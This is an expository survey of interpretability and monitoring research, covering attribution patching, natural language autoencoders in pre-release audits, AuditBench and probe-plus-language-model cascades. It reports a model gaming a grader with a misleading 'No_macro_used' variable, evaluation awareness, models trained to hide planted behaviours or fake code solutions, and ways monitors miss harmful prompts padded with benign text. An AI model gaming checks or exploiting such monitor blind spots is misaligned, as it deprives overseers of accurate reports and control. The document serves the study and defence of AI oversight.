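A researcher can improve the estimate without extra work by patching a neuron just after its activation function, the curve that turns its input into its output, rather than just before it. The exact effect is the same at either point, but the estimate is better after the function because less of the remaining path is nonlinear. *When Attribution Patching Lies* (Zhang and Wang, 2026) reports a median error on Pythia-410M of 35% before the function and 4% after it.

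The exact test can also miss components. If later layers compensate for a patched component, the measured effect is small even though the component normally performs the computation. Averaging over prompts hides components that matter for only one prompt, and Kramár and colleagues saw a few that responded only to a particular name.

### Bounding the effects still missed

Even with both repairs, AtP\* can miss components. Testing all the rejected ones would cost as much as having no cheap stage, so Kramár and colleagues devised a diagnostic that patches many of them at once:

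1. Run AtP\* on all components and set aside those with the highest estimates for exact tests. The published examples set aside 1,024.
2. Pick a random subset of the remaining components, including each with a small probability such as 1%.
3. Patch the whole subset in a single rerun and record the effect. Repeat with many new subsets.
4. For each component, take the average effect of the subsets that contain it and subtract the average effect of those that don't. Call the difference *d* and its standard error *s*.
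5. Choose a size θ and test, for each component, whether the data rule out an effect of θ or more. The test statistic is t = (θ − |d|)/s.
6. Find the smallest θ that the data rule out for every component at the chosen confidence level.

Suppose *d* is 0.02 and *s* is 0.01 for one component. With many samples, 99% confidence requires a *t* of about 2.33, so the data rule out effects above 0.02 + 2.33 × 0.01, or about 0.043. If no other component has a higher limit, 0.043 is the bound for all of them. The bound needs no correction for testing thousands of components, because it holds only if every component passes.

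The method needs fewer reruns because each one provides evidence about every component, whether or not it was in the subset. This works only if the components' effects roughly add up. If patching two components together does something that patching each alone does not, the estimate of *d* is biased, and the bias grows with the probability in step 2. The test also assumes that the recorded effects are approximately normally distributed, which seemed to hold when the researchers checked. Verdicts from an AI judge do not add up in this way, so a judge cascade needs samples of individual rejected items instead.

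Kramár and colleagues tried the diagnostic on Pythia-12B. In a case with one large miss, the bound settled near that component's true effect fairly early. In another case, with many prompts and no large miss, the bound kept falling as samples accumulated. In that second case, the diagnostic took much less compute than running the exact test on the top 1,024 components for every prompt pair.

### Correcting the estimates that look unreliable

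Zhang and Wang attribute most of the error to curvature in the rest of the network. Write δ for *a′* − *a*, and *H* for the matrix of second derivatives of *L*, which describes how the gradient itself changes as the activation changes. Then

exact effect = Î + ½ δᵀHδ + remainder

Their correction adds the middle term, which takes one further backward pass. They also divide the absolute size of that term by the absolute size of Î to get a reliability score, and flag a component if its score is above a threshold such as 0.3. (A high score means that the estimate is unreliable.)

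In the attention example, the middle term is −0.31 and the estimate is −0.08, so the score is about 4 and the component is clearly flagged. The corrected estimate of −0.39 is closer, but it is still only a ninth of the exact value, −3.51, because the curvature at *z* = 6 is little help in predicting the curve at *z* = −2. Zhang and Wang's multi-step version splits the patch into equal steps and measures slope and curvature again at each one. With five steps, the estimate is −3.68, within 5% of the exact value.

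With a threshold of 0.3, the score flagged 7.0% of components in Pythia-410M, 14.9% in Qwen2.5-1.5B and 19.0% in Gemma-2-2B. Correcting only those reduced the median error by 10.1%, 23.9% and 30.1%. When Zhang and Wang corrected every attention head in the same three models, the reductions were 72%, 90% and 90%, so selective correction missed most of the possible reduction. A lower threshold of 0.1 did better on GPT-2, where selective correction kept 97% of the gain on the most important heads with 28% of the computation.

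It is less clear how flagging components saves computation. The reliability score contains the correction, so anyone who has computed a component's score can correct its estimate without further computation. Flagging makes more sense for choosing which components get the multi-step version or an exact test.

As a filter, the score has high recall but raises many false alarms. In a sample of 3,600 heads and neurons from Pythia-410M, it flagged 40% (about 1,440) and caught 89% of the estimates that were off by more than half. About 520 of the flagged components had errors that large, and the score missed about 64 others.

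Attribution patching can miss an important component, as it did in GPT-2. Given the prompt "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to", the model should continue with "Mary". One attention head in the fifth layer detects the repeated name and has the seventh-largest exact effect of the 144 heads. Attribution patching ranked it 27th, so a cascade that tested only the top 20 would have missed it. The reliability score flagged the head at 1.32, and the correction moved it up to 12th.

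The correction can also increase the error. On this name task in Pythia-410M, the single-step version raised the error on the five most important heads from 22% to 47%, while five steps reduced it to 18%. On factual questions in Llama-3.1-8B, five steps reduced the error only from 53% to 49%.

Zhang and Wang report that their method also beats AtP\*, with a median error of 1.0% against 2.9% on attention heads in Pythia-410M. However, they had to write their own version of AtP\*, and they describe its GradDrop step as suppressing gradients from components whose activation region changes. The original GradDrop blocks gradients through each layer in turn, so the comparison may not be a fair test of AtP\*.

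### Learning from a few exact tests

Zhang, Zheng and Wang (2026), in *Correcting Attribution Patching with a Few Exact Measurements*, use exact tests of a few components to improve the estimates for the rest. On a single prompt, many of the estimates' errors have the same sign, so measuring a small sample can reveal roughly how far to shift the other estimates.

A feed-forward layer of Gemma-2-9B has 14,336 neurons, and the method runs 256 exact tests on it. It sorts the neurons by the size of their estimated effects, divides them into eight equal groups and tests eight neurons at random from each. Each of these 64 tests gives an error, the exact effect minus the estimate. The method adds the median error to the estimate of every neuron it leaves untested, and uses the other 192 tests on the neurons with the largest estimates. The median is safer than the mean because a few errors are very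 large. For errors of 0.02, 0.03, 0.03, 0.04 and 0.90, the median is 0.03 and the mean is 0.20.

On three tasks, this reduced the average error by 17% to 26% compared with using the same running time for exact tests of the largest estimates. On Qwen3-32B, where 256 tests cover 1% of a layer's neurons, the reduction was 14% to 18%. The following results are for the name task on Gemma-2-9B. Relative error is the sum of the absolute errors divided by the sum of the absolute effects.

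| Method | Relative error | Seconds per layer |
|---|---|---|
| Attribution patching alone | 1.47% | 0.3 |
| Attribution patching, then exact tests of the largest estimates | 1.29% | 2.6 |
| AtP\*, then exact tests of the largest estimates | 1.29% | 3.5 |
| Second-order correction of 256 neurons | 1.32% | 18.7 |
| Sample-based shift and exact tests | 0.95% | 2.7 |
| Exact tests of every neuron | 0% | 125 |

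The second-order correction, Zhang and Wang's own earlier method, is slower and less accurate here. But the 256 neurons in this comparison were chosen by the size of their estimates, not by the reliability score, so it doesn't test the flagging. The last row shows that exact testing is sometimes practical. At 125 seconds per layer, testing all 42 layers would take about an hour and a half for one prompt.

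For an auditor who wants to find the most important neurons, the gain is smaller than the table suggests. Testing the neurons with the largest estimates found nearly all of the top ten, and the shift didn't improve on that. Adding the same number to every untested estimate lowers the average error, but it doesn't identify a neuron whose estimate is far too low.

A control experiment shows why the random sample is necessary. Zhang and colleagues calculated the shift from the neurons with the largest estimates, which a cascade would test anyway. Using that shift increased the error in eight of nine settings and nearly doubled it on the name task in Gemma. The errors of the escalated neurons did not predict the errors of the rejected ones well.

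The same problem appeared when Zhang and colleagues applied corrections from one set of prompts to another. The estimates for an attention head tend to have similar errors across prompts of the same task, so exact tests on 50 prompts can correct the estimate of its average effect on later prompts. This reduced the error of the averages by 75% to 79% in two models on factual questions, but increased it by 52% on the name task in Qwen2.5-7B. The tests had concentrated on heads with large estimates, which they consider a likely cause of the increase.

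## Reading activations as text in audits before release

An exact test of components needs a chosen behaviour and two matched prompts, but before a release auditors often have only a transcript in which the model did something odd. Natural language autoencoders are useful at that point because they turn an activation directly into English. Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni and colleagues (2026) developed the method at Anthropic and used it to audit Claude models, as described in *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations*. Generating the descriptions takes so much compute that auditors can read them for only a small share of tokens, and the rule that picks those tokens acts as a low-compute stage in the cascade.

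### From activation to English and back

A natural language autoencoder consists of two models, both made from copies of the model under audit. The verbalizer receives an activation *h* in the place where the vector for an input token would normally go, and writes a description of a few short paragraphs. The reconstructor, which keeps only the layers up to the one that produced *h*, reads the description and computes a vector *ĥ*. Training reduces the average squared distance between the two:

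error = average of ‖h − ĥ‖²

The reconstructor learns by ordinary regression, and the verbalizer by reinforcement learning. The verbalizer samples descriptions, and training makes those with a lower error more likely. Researchers usually report the share of variance explained, which is 1 − error / (average of ‖h − h̄‖²), where *h̄* is the mean activation. If activations have an average squared distance of 0.5 from their mean and the error is 0.15, the share is 0.7. Anthropic's autoencoders reached 0.6 to 0.8. *How robust are natural language autoencoders* reports 0.7 on a Qwen model with only 20,000 training documents.

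This objective doesn't require the description to be true, or even readable. In some early runs, the text became garbled while the score rose. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues therefore begin by training both models on summaries that Claude Opus 4.5 wrote of the text leading up to each activation. They also penalize the verbalizer for drifting from the style of those summaries.

### Anthropic's audits

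Early versions of Claude Opus 4.6 sometimes answered English prompts in Russian or another language. The text descriptions of the model's activations referred to Russian long before the answer began, in one transcript even before the user mentioned vodka. The researchers suspected that some training examples paired a prompt translated into English with a response left in the original language, and later found such examples.

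Claude Mythos Preview, another Anthropic model, had to complete a task without using macros. It used one anyway and added a variable called "No_macro_used", set to true. Text descriptions of the model's activations presented the variable as a way to mislead a grader, although its output never mentioned a grader. Anthropic's researchers found similar signs of reasoning about an unmentioned grader while training Claude Opus 4.8, as Bazzani and Mossing report in *Evaluating and Improving Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026).

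The most systematic use is to look for evaluation awareness, where a model recognizes that it is being tested, whether or not it says so. For each transcript, Fraser-Taliente and colleagues picked 50 random tokens from the model's responses and generated a description for each. A language model then judged whether each description referred to a test, and marked the transcript if at least one did. The judge agreed with human labels on 97% of 186 descriptions. It marked more than 5% of transcripts on 10 of 16 evaluations, and on seven of those ten the model never said it suspected a test. Anthropic's public announcement, *Natural Language Autoencoders* (2026), reports rates of 26% on the coding benchmark SWE-bench Verified and under 1% on ordinary conversations.

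These percentages are useful for comparing evaluations, but they don't measure how strongly the model suspects a test. The researchers checked the measure by rewriting prompts to look more realistic and by steering the model's activations towards or away from awareness of being tested. The percentages generally moved in the expected direction. Šekrst and Geld object in *Natural Language Autoencoders Identify Without Explaining* (2026) that a state encoding how artificial a prompt looks would respond in the same way, whether or not the model believes anything about being tested.

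Anthropic also set up an auditing game with a version of Claude Haiku 3.5 that had a planted motive. Its trainers had given it fabricated research about the biases of reward models, which grade answers during training. They had also taught it to exploit those biases, for example by putting chocolate in recipes, and to hide that it was doing so. An auditing agent won if it found the motive behind these odd habits. Without access to the training data, agents with the autoencoder won 12% to 15% of the time, and agents with other tools won less than 3% of the time, according to Anthropic. The autoencoder helped agents connect a habit to its cause but did not significantly increase the number of habits they found. When agents could search the pretraining data, which contained the fabricated research, searching worked well and the autoencoder added nothing.

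### The cost of describing every token

Anthropic's verbalizers produce about 500 tokens of description for each activation. At one activation per token, a transcript of 10,000 tokens, roughly the practical limit according to Fraser-Taliente and colleagues, would give a judge 5 million tokens to read. Sampling 50 of the transcript's tokens would reduce that to 25,000.

Random sampling easily misses a short passage. If the passage makes up a share *q* of the response, the chance that 50 random tokens all miss it is about (1 − q)⁵⁰. That is 8% when the passage is 5% of the response and 61% when it is 1%. In a test that gave Claude the chance to blackmail an engineer, the descriptions showed awareness of being tested less often than the model's own text did, and the researchers attribute this partly to sampling. Better sampling alone would not have solved the problem, because even the descriptions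 of tokens right next to an open remark about being tested did not mention a test.

Flagging a transcript whenever the judge flags any one of its descriptions also multiplies false alarms. If the judge wrongly flags one description in a thousand, and its mistakes are independent, about 5% of harmless transcripts will be flagged.

### Choosing which tokens to read

Torrielli, Barmina and colleagues (2026), in *Selecting the Most Informative Tokens in Natural Language Autoencoders*, first generated a description for every token in their transcripts, 4.7 million in all, to find out what a good selection rule would keep. They used the released verbalizers for four open models, and each description was about 130 tokens long. A language model then judged whether each description was about the threat under audit.

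The transcripts came from four datasets. OpenPromptInjection and Tensor Trust contain prompt injections, which are instructions meant to hijack the model. Liars' Bench contains honest and dishonest answers. The fourth contains transcripts from "taboo" models, which were fine-tuned to hint at a secret word without saying it.

The researchers computed 13 signals for each token from one forward pass, such as the model's uncertainty about the next token, the spread of its attention and the size of the activation. These signals and weighted pairs of them gave 247 candidate rules. The researchers compared these rules with a simple classifier that used only the token's position and whether it belonged to the system message, a user message, a reply or the formatting in between. The classifier needs no forward pass but must be trained on transcripts with judged descriptions.

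Chat structure ranked tokens better than the best single signal in 12 of 14 combinations of dataset and model. Across the ten combinations where relevant descriptions were uncommon, if an auditor read eight descriptions per transcript, 49% would be relevant when chosen by structure, 39% when chosen by the selected pairs of signals, and 19% when chosen at random.

The next table shows the audit success rate when the auditor reads descriptions for 5% of the tokens, as a percentage of the success rate from describing every token. An audit succeeds if at least one description is about the threat. In the last column, success requires three such descriptions.

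| Dataset | Random choice | Chat structure | Chat structure, three required |
|---|---|---|---|
| OpenPromptInjection | 76.1% | 99.5% | 78.5% |
| Taboo models | 59.4% | 95.8% | 56.8% |
| Tensor Trust | 100% | 100% | 99.8% |

The Tensor Trust row is weak evidence about selection, because 68% to 86% of all descriptions there counted as relevant. Its prompts include an instruction to protect an access code, and the judge counted a description as relevant even if it only showed the model obeying that instruction. On Liars' Bench, where the evidence is spread over the whole conversation, chat structure kept 81.3%.

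The figures for the other two datasets are high partly because each dataset puts the threat in a fixed part of the conversation, which the classifier can learn. An attacker who knew the rule could put the threat somewhere else. The transcripts are also short, with median lengths between 74 and 264 tokens, so 5% means about 4 to 13 descriptions. Results may differ on long agent transcripts, where triage matters most.

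The signals have another weakness that AUROC does not show, and it makes the audit fail if the auditor reads only one description. In seven of the ten combinations with few relevant descriptions, the token that the best signal ranked first never had a relevant description. Some of these signals peak at tokens such as the first in the transcript, where a few very large values that hardly depend on the text dominate the activation.

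An auditor also has to know the threat to tell whether high or low values of a signal are suspicious. The models' next-token predictions were fairly certain inside injected instructions, which are fluent text, but uncertain where the models were withholding a secret word. A rule that flags uncertainty would therefore do worse than chance at detecting the injections.

### Averaging over tokens

Bazzani and Mossing average the activations in each window of tokens and describe the average, instead of skipping tokens. With 64-token windows, a 10,000-token transcript needs 157 descriptions.

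Averaging over a 64-token window reduces a signal on only one token to a sixty-fourth of its strength, but preserves a signal on every token while unrelated content tends to cancel out. Bazzani and Mossing saw both patterns in Qwen3-8B. On taboo models, where descriptions name the secret word mostly at the start of the model's turn, wider windows steadily reduced the success rate. In another test, the model had to look up a record with a broken tool and sometimes invented the result. Wider windows revealed more of these inventions until the window became longer than the invented passage.

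The researchers also trained a verbalizer on a mix of single activations and averages over 4, 16, 64 and 256 tokens, which made it better at recovering secret words from wide windows. An auditor could combine this with selection by describing the tokens at the start of each turn individually and averaging the rest.

### Reporting the activation or restating the input

A verbalizer that only summarized the text before each token would pass many tests. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues acknowledge that a language model given the full input would probably score highly on all five evaluations they use to track how informative descriptions become. Their verbalizer starts out imitating summaries, and its descriptions sometimes quote the input word for word. *Do Activation Verbalization Methods Convey Privileged Information?* (2025) describes training Llama 3 8B to reconstruct whole prompts from middle-layer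 activations. To the extent that such reconstruction works, a verbalizer can answer questions about a prompt correctly without revealing anything about how the model processed it.

The taboo models provide the best evidence against mere restatement. Torrielli and colleagues gave identical prompts to three versions of each base model, fine-tuned to conceal "moon", "ship" or "snow". The prompts contained none of these words. Yet on the prompt tokens, the descriptions included the word that version concealed at 12% to 25% of positions and another version's word at no more than 2.8%. The verbalizer had trained only on the original base model, so the difference must have come from the activations. The auditing game is weaker evidence because Anthropic made that verbalizer from the misaligned model, so its descriptions may have drawn on information about the fabricated research in its own weights.

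Bazzani and Mossing found a case between the two. They asked Qwen3-8B to infer a blogger's age, the period of a book or the native language of an essay's writer. For almost every phrasing of the question, it was more accurate when reading a few descriptions of its own activations than when reading the text. Claude Opus 4.8 did much better from the text alone. So the text already contained the information, and the descriptions made it usable for a weaker model.

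Details in the descriptions are less reliable than themes. *Train the Model, Not the Reader* (Dingeto, 2026) replaced each of 1,517 specific claims in descriptions of Qwen2.5-7B activations with a false alternative, and the reconstruction got clearly worse for only about 2% of them. Paraphrasing the descriptions hardly affected the reconstruction, while masking their content words ruined it, which suggests that the reconstruction depends mainly on the general subject. The 2% is a lower bound, since a related check detected a topic known to be in the activation only 28% of the time. Many of the details may not have been in the activation, because probes also recovered specific facts much less accurately than the general subject.

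Editing a description can change what the model does. Fraser-Taliente and colleagues changed "rabbit" to "mouse", along with related words, in the description of a half-finished couplet. They then added the resulting difference in activations to the model, and in about half the attempts it rhymed with "mouse" or "house" instead. This shows that the description identified a direction with a causal effect. Šekrst and Geld point out that identifying a state doesn't explain its role. For example, a description might link a state to words like "sorry" and add that the model is softening bad news. If the link to those words is enough to rebuild the activation, the claim about softening bad news can be false without affecting the score.

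### What a judge can settle from a description

A cascade would naturally escalate a doubtful description to a stronger judge. *On the Monitorability of Natural Language Autoencoders* (Denamganaï, 2026) tested how much a judge can learn from the description alone. For each of about 95 conversations per model, a language model wrote a true account and several fluent alternatives with one or two claims changed. Judges then ranked the accounts using different evidence.

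The score is the gain over a floor, which is the judge's result when it receives evidence from the wrong conversation:

gain = (result − floor) / (1 − floor)

If the floor is 0.30 and the judge reaches 0.65, the gain is 50%.

Readers of the descriptions could usually tell which conversation an account came from. Gains on that task for Qwen2.5-7B were 58% to 74%, a range that includes readers working directly from the activation. Telling the true account from altered versions of it was much harder. A language model reading the descriptions gained 12% for Qwen and about 25% for Gemma 3 12B. The same model gained 92% to 100% when it read the transcripts, so the low gains were not due to its ability as a judge.

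If the transcript settles a fact, a description can't contain more information about that fact than the transcript does. The Qwen3-8B result is compatible with this, because a weak reader may miss information that is in a text. An auditor with a strong judge should give the judge the transcript as well as the description.

Descriptions would be most valuable for facts about the model's processing that the transcript doesn't reveal. Denamganaï tested whether judges could learn one such fact from descriptions, namely whether a hint in the prompt had caused the model's answer to a multiple-choice question. Rerunning the model without the hint showed whether it had. A probe could find this information in the activations, but the descriptions never mentioned the hint, and judges reading them recovered little of the information. A stronger judge cannot recover what the verbalizer left out, so a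 doubtful case should go to a probe, a steering experiment or a rerun with a changed prompt.

A high reconstruction score doesn't guarantee true descriptions. Suppose a verbalizer always swaps "honest" and "deceptive", and the reconstructor has learned to swap them back. The reconstruction is unchanged, but the text misleads every human reader. Denamganaï proves the general version of this argument.

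Better training helps with some of these problems. Near the end of training, Bazzani and Mossing added a reward for claims that a judge could confirm from the text and a penalty for false ones, which made the descriptions substantially more accurate. Using the reward and penalty throughout training made the descriptions vague. Training for longer on reconstruction alone did not reliably help. After the first 100 rounds, the descriptions scored lower on revealing mathematical reasoning and identifying a book's period, even though reconstruction kept improving.

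### AuditBench

Most of these tests measure whether a description contains the right information. In *AuditBench*, Sheshadri, Ewart and colleagues (2026) measured whether tools of this kind help an investigator reach the right conclusion. They trained 56 versions of Llama 3.3 70B, four for each of 14 hidden behaviours, such as flattering users, favouring Russia's geopolitical interests or faking solutions to impossible programming tasks. Two of the four learned the behaviour from example conversations and two from documents describing it. Within each pair, the researchers trained one model not to confess with a weaker method and the other with a stronger one.

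The investigator is an agent based on Claude Haiku 4.5, one of Anthropic's smaller models. It can chat with the target and use one additional tool. After generating 25,000 tokens, it submits ten guesses, and a language model decides whether any of them describes the hidden behaviour. Each combination of target and tool gets 16 runs.

Three of the tools elicit unusual text from the target. Prefilling forces the first words of the target's reply, user sampling makes it write the user's next message, and text completion makes it continue raw text outside the chat format. In the automated versions, another model generates many varied prompts and returns all the results to the agent.

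| Tool, in addition to chat | Share of runs that found the behaviour |
|---|---|
| Automated text completion | 58.0% |
| Automated user sampling | 53.2% |
| Automated prefilling | 51.6% |
| None | 35.5% |
| The same three tools, operated by the agent | 34.5–35.0% |
| Transcripts from Petri, an automated tester | 30.9% |
| Steering the target towards honesty | 22.3% |

Tools that use the target's internals helped only on some models. They included sparse autoencoders, two kinds of steering, and activation oracles, which resemble verbalizers but answer questions about an activation. On models that had learned from documents and had the weaker training against confession, these tools raised the average success rate from 40.2% to 46.9%. On models with the stronger training, they lowered it by nearly four percentage points. AuditBench did not test natural language autoencoders, so it is unclear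 how they would compare.

### When a good tool doesn't help the agent

Some AuditBench tools produced relevant evidence but did not improve the investigation, partly because the agent ignored them. In two thirds of the runs where text completion was available, the agent never used it. Agents operating the tool themselves succeeded in only about 15% of runs on behaviours that the automated version reliably revealed.

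Other tools distracted the agent. Agents that read Petri's summaries questioned the target about a third as often as agents with chat alone. They found deference to mistaken users more often, in 41 of 64 runs compared with 17 for chat alone, but found the animal welfare behaviour less often, in 37 runs compared with 60. Steering towards honesty made targets confess to faults they did not have, which led the agent to follow false leads.

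Agents also failed to interpret good evidence. For a model that faked programming solutions by hardcoding the expected test results, a sparse autoencoder returned features about the input and output formats of competitive programming problems. The agent then asked general questions about puzzles and code, and missed the behaviour. The same tool worked well on a model biased against AI regulation, raising the agent's successful runs from 1 to 8 out of 16 on one version.

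An investigating agent changes its behaviour according to what it receives, whereas the expensive judge in the simple cascades described earlier handles each escalated item the same way regardless of the cheap stage. Suppose an agent succeeds in 36% of runs without a tool, and a new tool gives correct evidence 80% of the time. The agent uses the tool in a third of runs and interprets correct evidence properly half the time, so the tool leads to success in 40% of those runs. In the other 60%, the agent has explored less on its own and succeeds only a tenth of the time. Its success rate is therefore 46% (0.40 + 0.60 × 0.10) when it uses the tool and about 39% over all runs, which is three percentage points higher than without the tool.

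Auditors can still use the accuracy of a cheap stage to discard bad designs. Sheshadri and colleagues developed their tools this way, checking on 12 of the models whether the output was informative before starting full runs. To choose between the remaining designs, an auditor has to run each one with the agent that will use it, on models with known faults, and compare the results with those of the agent working alone.

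## Probes that pass uncertain conversations to a language model

A natural language autoencoder writes a few paragraphs about each activation, which a judge then has to read. A probe instead reduces the activations of a whole conversation to one number, the estimated probability that the conversation is of the kind the operator is looking for. This takes so little compute that an operator can run the probe on every conversation and a language model on only some of them, and the hard part is choosing which ones.

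### How a probe works

The simplest probe is logistic regression. It multiplies each number in a token's activation by a learned weight and adds up the results, written θ·*a*. To train it, a researcher runs the model on labelled examples, saves the activations from one layer, and adjusts the probe's weights, but not the model's, until the positive examples score high and the negative ones low.

A conversation has many tokens, so the probe also has to combine their scores. McKenzie, Pawar and colleagues (2025), in *Detecting High-Stakes Interactions with Activation Probes*, compared six ways of doing this, including the average, the maximum and the score of the last token alone. They settled on an attention probe, which learns two sets of weights. The first, θᵥ, scores each token for the concept, and the second, θ_q, sets how much the token counts:

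f = Σ wₜ (θᵥ·aₜ), where wₜ = exp(θ_q·aₜ) / Σ exp(θ_q·aₛ)

The probe's output is p = 1/(1 + e⁻ᶠ), a number between 0 and 1.

In one example, the word "jammer" had a high concept score, but the probe gave more weight to "research" and "purposes" and rated the prompt low-stakes. If the three concept scores were 4, −2 and −2, and their weights were 0.2, 0.4 and 0.4, *f* would be −0.8 and the output would be 0.31. Using a plain average of the scores would give an output of 0.50, and using the maximum would give 0.98. The three designs that use every token did best overall, probably because the stakes of a conversation usually depend on context more than on a single word.

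The probe needs about 16,000 operations per token on Llama 3.3 70B, whose activations have 8,192 numbers. A separate monitor with 8 billion parameters needs about 16 billion, a million times as many, and Llama 70B used as a monitor needs 140 billion. This comparison assumes that Llama 70B is already answering the user, so its activations require no extra computation. McKenzie and colleagues take them from layer 31 of 80, so running the model only to feed the probe would add roughly 54 billion operations per token.

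### A probe for high-stakes conversations

McKenzie and colleagues wanted to find conversations that could lead to significant harm. A conversation can be high-stakes even if the user intends no harm, such as when someone asks for medical advice. They had GPT-4o write about 8,000 training examples in four languages and several tones. Their first attempts relied too heavily on giveaway words, so they had GPT-4o write pairs of situations, one high-stakes and one low-stakes, and then a message that someone in each situation might send. They also used a simple word-counting classifier to find and remove examples dominated by giveaway words.

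The probe had a mean AUROC of 0.916 on six outside datasets, which include clinical notes, conversations between doctors and patients, and attempts to elicit harmful answers. This score is similar to that of language models with 8 to 12 billion parameters. At a false positive rate of 1%, the probe caught 43% of the high-stakes cases, while the best language model caught 55%. Neither detection rate is high enough for a monitor that works alone.

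The researchers suggest using the probe as a first filter at a false positive rate of 20% to 40%, where it catches far more. On mostly harmless traffic, the language model would then still cost 20% to 40% as much as running it on everything, so the million-fold saving doesn't apply to the whole system.

A monitor with a higher AUROC can still miss many cases at strict thresholds. In *From Probe Scores to Alarm Policies*, Gao (2026) tested monitors that combine activations with features of the visible text. One reached an AUROC of 0.957 on the high-stakes benchmark. It detected 64% of the high-stakes cases with a threshold fixed in advance for a 5% false alarm rate, and 74% with one fixed for 10%.

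Gao found a worse mismatch on AgentDojo, a benchmark that tests whether hidden instructions can hijack an agent. One probe had an AUROC of 0.922 but detected none of the 38 positive cases at the threshold meant to give 5% false alarms. Two other monitors had false alarm rates of 18.7% and 20.0% on the test cases at thresholds meant to give 10%. The ranking was good on average, but a strict threshold depends on the highest-scoring harmless cases, and these differed between calibration and test.

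McKenzie and colleagues also wrote about 100 prompts to find the probe's weak points. The probe rated a question about leaving through "emergency exit doors" with a food delivery as high-stakes, but its rating changed when they removed the word "emergency". Jokes, ethical-sounding language and harmless text around a serious request sometimes lowered its score. Examples included a prompt advocating "responsible money laundering" and a request for a three-day itinerary in Barcelona followed by instructions for harassing people in the street.

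### Escalating the middle of the batch

A natural rule is to escalate the conversations that the probe is least certain about. One could measure uncertainty by how close the score is to 0.5, but the probe's scores were mostly too low compared with GPT-4o's ratings, so 0.5 was not where it made the most mistakes. McKenzie and colleagues used the median instead:

1. Score every conversation in a batch with the probe and rank them.
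2. Send the k% nearest the middle of the ranking to the language model. With *k* at 20, these are the conversations between the 40th and 60th percentiles.
3. For those conversations, average the probe's score and the language model's. A probe score of 0.40 and a language model score of 0.90 give 0.65.
4. Keep the probe's score for all the others.

This is a two-sided filter whose thresholds change with each batch. The setting *k* fixes the number of calls to the language model, so the cost is easy to plan.

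The cascade usually had a higher AUROC than either judge alone at the same cost. With a fine-tuned Llama 8B as the second judge, passing it 40% of the conversations worked as well as passing it all of them. Most second judges improved the result, including some that were worse than the probe, which suggests that the two judges made different mistakes. However, a prompted model with 1 billion parameters made the results much worse. The strongest judge, a prompted Llama 70B, did better alone than in any cascade, although the cascade came close for much less money.

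Some of this improvement comes from averaging the two scores rather than from the choice of conversations. Two judges with different errors often do better together even when both score every conversation. Averaging also limits the harm from a poor language model, since a wrong score from it moves the final score only half as far as it would if it replaced the probe's score. For the same reason, a correct score from the language model can't fully correct a badly wrong one from the probe.

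### Balanced tests and real traffic

The median probe score is a sensible place to look for doubtful cases only because McKenzie and colleagues made half of each test set high-stakes. A perfect ranking would therefore split the two classes exactly at the median, and most mistakes in a fairly good ranking would be near it.

Suppose instead that one conversation in a thousand is high-stakes. A perfect ranking would put the border at the 99.9th percentile, but the rule with *k* at 20 would still escalate conversations between the 40th and 60th percentiles. Almost all of these would be harmless. The window would reach the border only if *k* were 99.8, and the language model would then read nearly every conversation.

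A real probe makes mistakes, but the rule would still use most of its language model calls on the wrong conversations. At an AUROC of 0.916, most high-stakes conversations would rank far above the middle, alongside a much larger number of false alarms. In a million conversations with 1,000 high-stakes ones, a 1% false positive rate means about 10,000 false alarms and 430 real finds. The language model would be most useful for separating those two groups, but the rule wouldn't send them to it.

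McKenzie and colleagues write that they would not recommend the median rule in a deployed system, where they expect a high-stakes flag to lead to further processing anyway. They also tried escalating the highest-scoring conversations, but the median rule performed better more consistently. On traffic with few high-stakes conversations, escalating the highest-scoring ones could easily work better.

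The test sets are also easier than real traffic. GPT-4o rated each conversation's stakes from 1 to 10, and the researchers removed conversations rated 4 to 7 or rated with low confidence. The remaining conversations therefore have fairly clear labels, even in the middle of the probe's ranking, and a good language model can often label them correctly. In real traffic, many conversations with uncertain probe scores would also be hard for a language model or a person to judge. Escalating them would take as much compute and probably help less.

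Routing by uncertainty also caps recall on any test set, as every two-sided filter does, because a dangerous conversation with a very low score never reaches the language model. In *Jev-as-a-Reward*, Lee, Moon and colleagues (2026) measured how often this happens with Jev, a decision model that reads text. They escalated every response for which Jev's confidence in its verdict was below 0.93, about 19% of the total. Of 267 responses that people had labelled harmful, Jev cleared 30 with confidence above that threshold, so 11.2% would never have reached the second judge. Jev did not label any harmless response as harmful with that much confidence.

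Raising the limit to 0.99 reduced the confident misses to 1.9% of the harmful responses but meant escalating 63% of all responses. An operator can therefore recover most of the lost recall, but only by giving up most of the saving.

### Delegation value

Pona, Kazemi and colleagues (2026), in *Calibrate-Then-Delegate*, argue that uncertainty is the wrong thing to measure. A call to the language model, which they call the expert, is worth paying for only if it improves the answer. They define the delegation value of an input *x* with true label *y* as

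v(x, y) = P_expert(y | x) − P_probe(y | x)

This value is the probability the expert assigns to the true label minus the probability the probe assigns to it. If the probe gives the true label 0.5 and the expert gives it 0.9, the value is 0.4. If both give it 0.5, the value is zero, and calling the expert would not help even though the probe is uncertain. A negative value means the expert gives the true label a lower probability than the probe does.

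This value depends on the true label, which isn't available for live traffic. Pona and colleagues therefore compute the value for labelled conversations and train a second probe to predict it from the activations. At run time, the first probe scores the conversation and the second predicts how much the expert would help. If the prediction is above a threshold λ, the system calls the expert and replaces the first probe's score with the expert's. The system can decide about each conversation as it arrives, whereas the median rule needs a batch.

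Two examples illustrate the difference. In both, the system processes batches of 128 and may escalate 20% of each batch, or about 25 conversations.

| | A wrist scan | Damaging a car |
|---|---|---|
| Content | Radiology report with cysts and a partly torn ligament | How to damage someone's car, with advice about the tyres |
| True label | Low-stakes | High-stakes |
| Probe's score | 0.05 | About 0 |
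| Expert's score | About 1 | About 1 |
| Delegation value | −0.95 | +1.00 |
| Closeness to the median, out of 128 | 24th | 100th |
| Median rule | Escalates | Doesn't escalate |
| Delegation-value probe | Doesn't escalate | Escalates |

The wrist report counts as uncertain although its score is 0.05, because the median rule looks only at rank and many scores in the batch were low. The probe was right, and the call makes the result worse: even the average of the two scores is 0.53, just over the halfway mark. (GPT-4o supplied the label here, and a doctor might side with the expert.)

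The probe was completely wrong about the car conversation and scored it so low that the median rule ranked 99 others ahead of it for escalation. The rule would escalate it only with a budget of at least 78%. The second probe could catch the mistake because its training examples included conversations where the first probe was confidently wrong and the expert was right. Both probes use the same activations, but the second learns a different pattern from them.

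### Gains and their source

Pona and colleagues tested the method on four of the six high-stakes datasets. The activations came from Llama 3.2 1B, a much smaller model than the original study used, and the expert was Gemma 3 27B. With a budget of 35%, the new method improved on the median rule by 4.0 points of AUROC and 2.8 points of accuracy.

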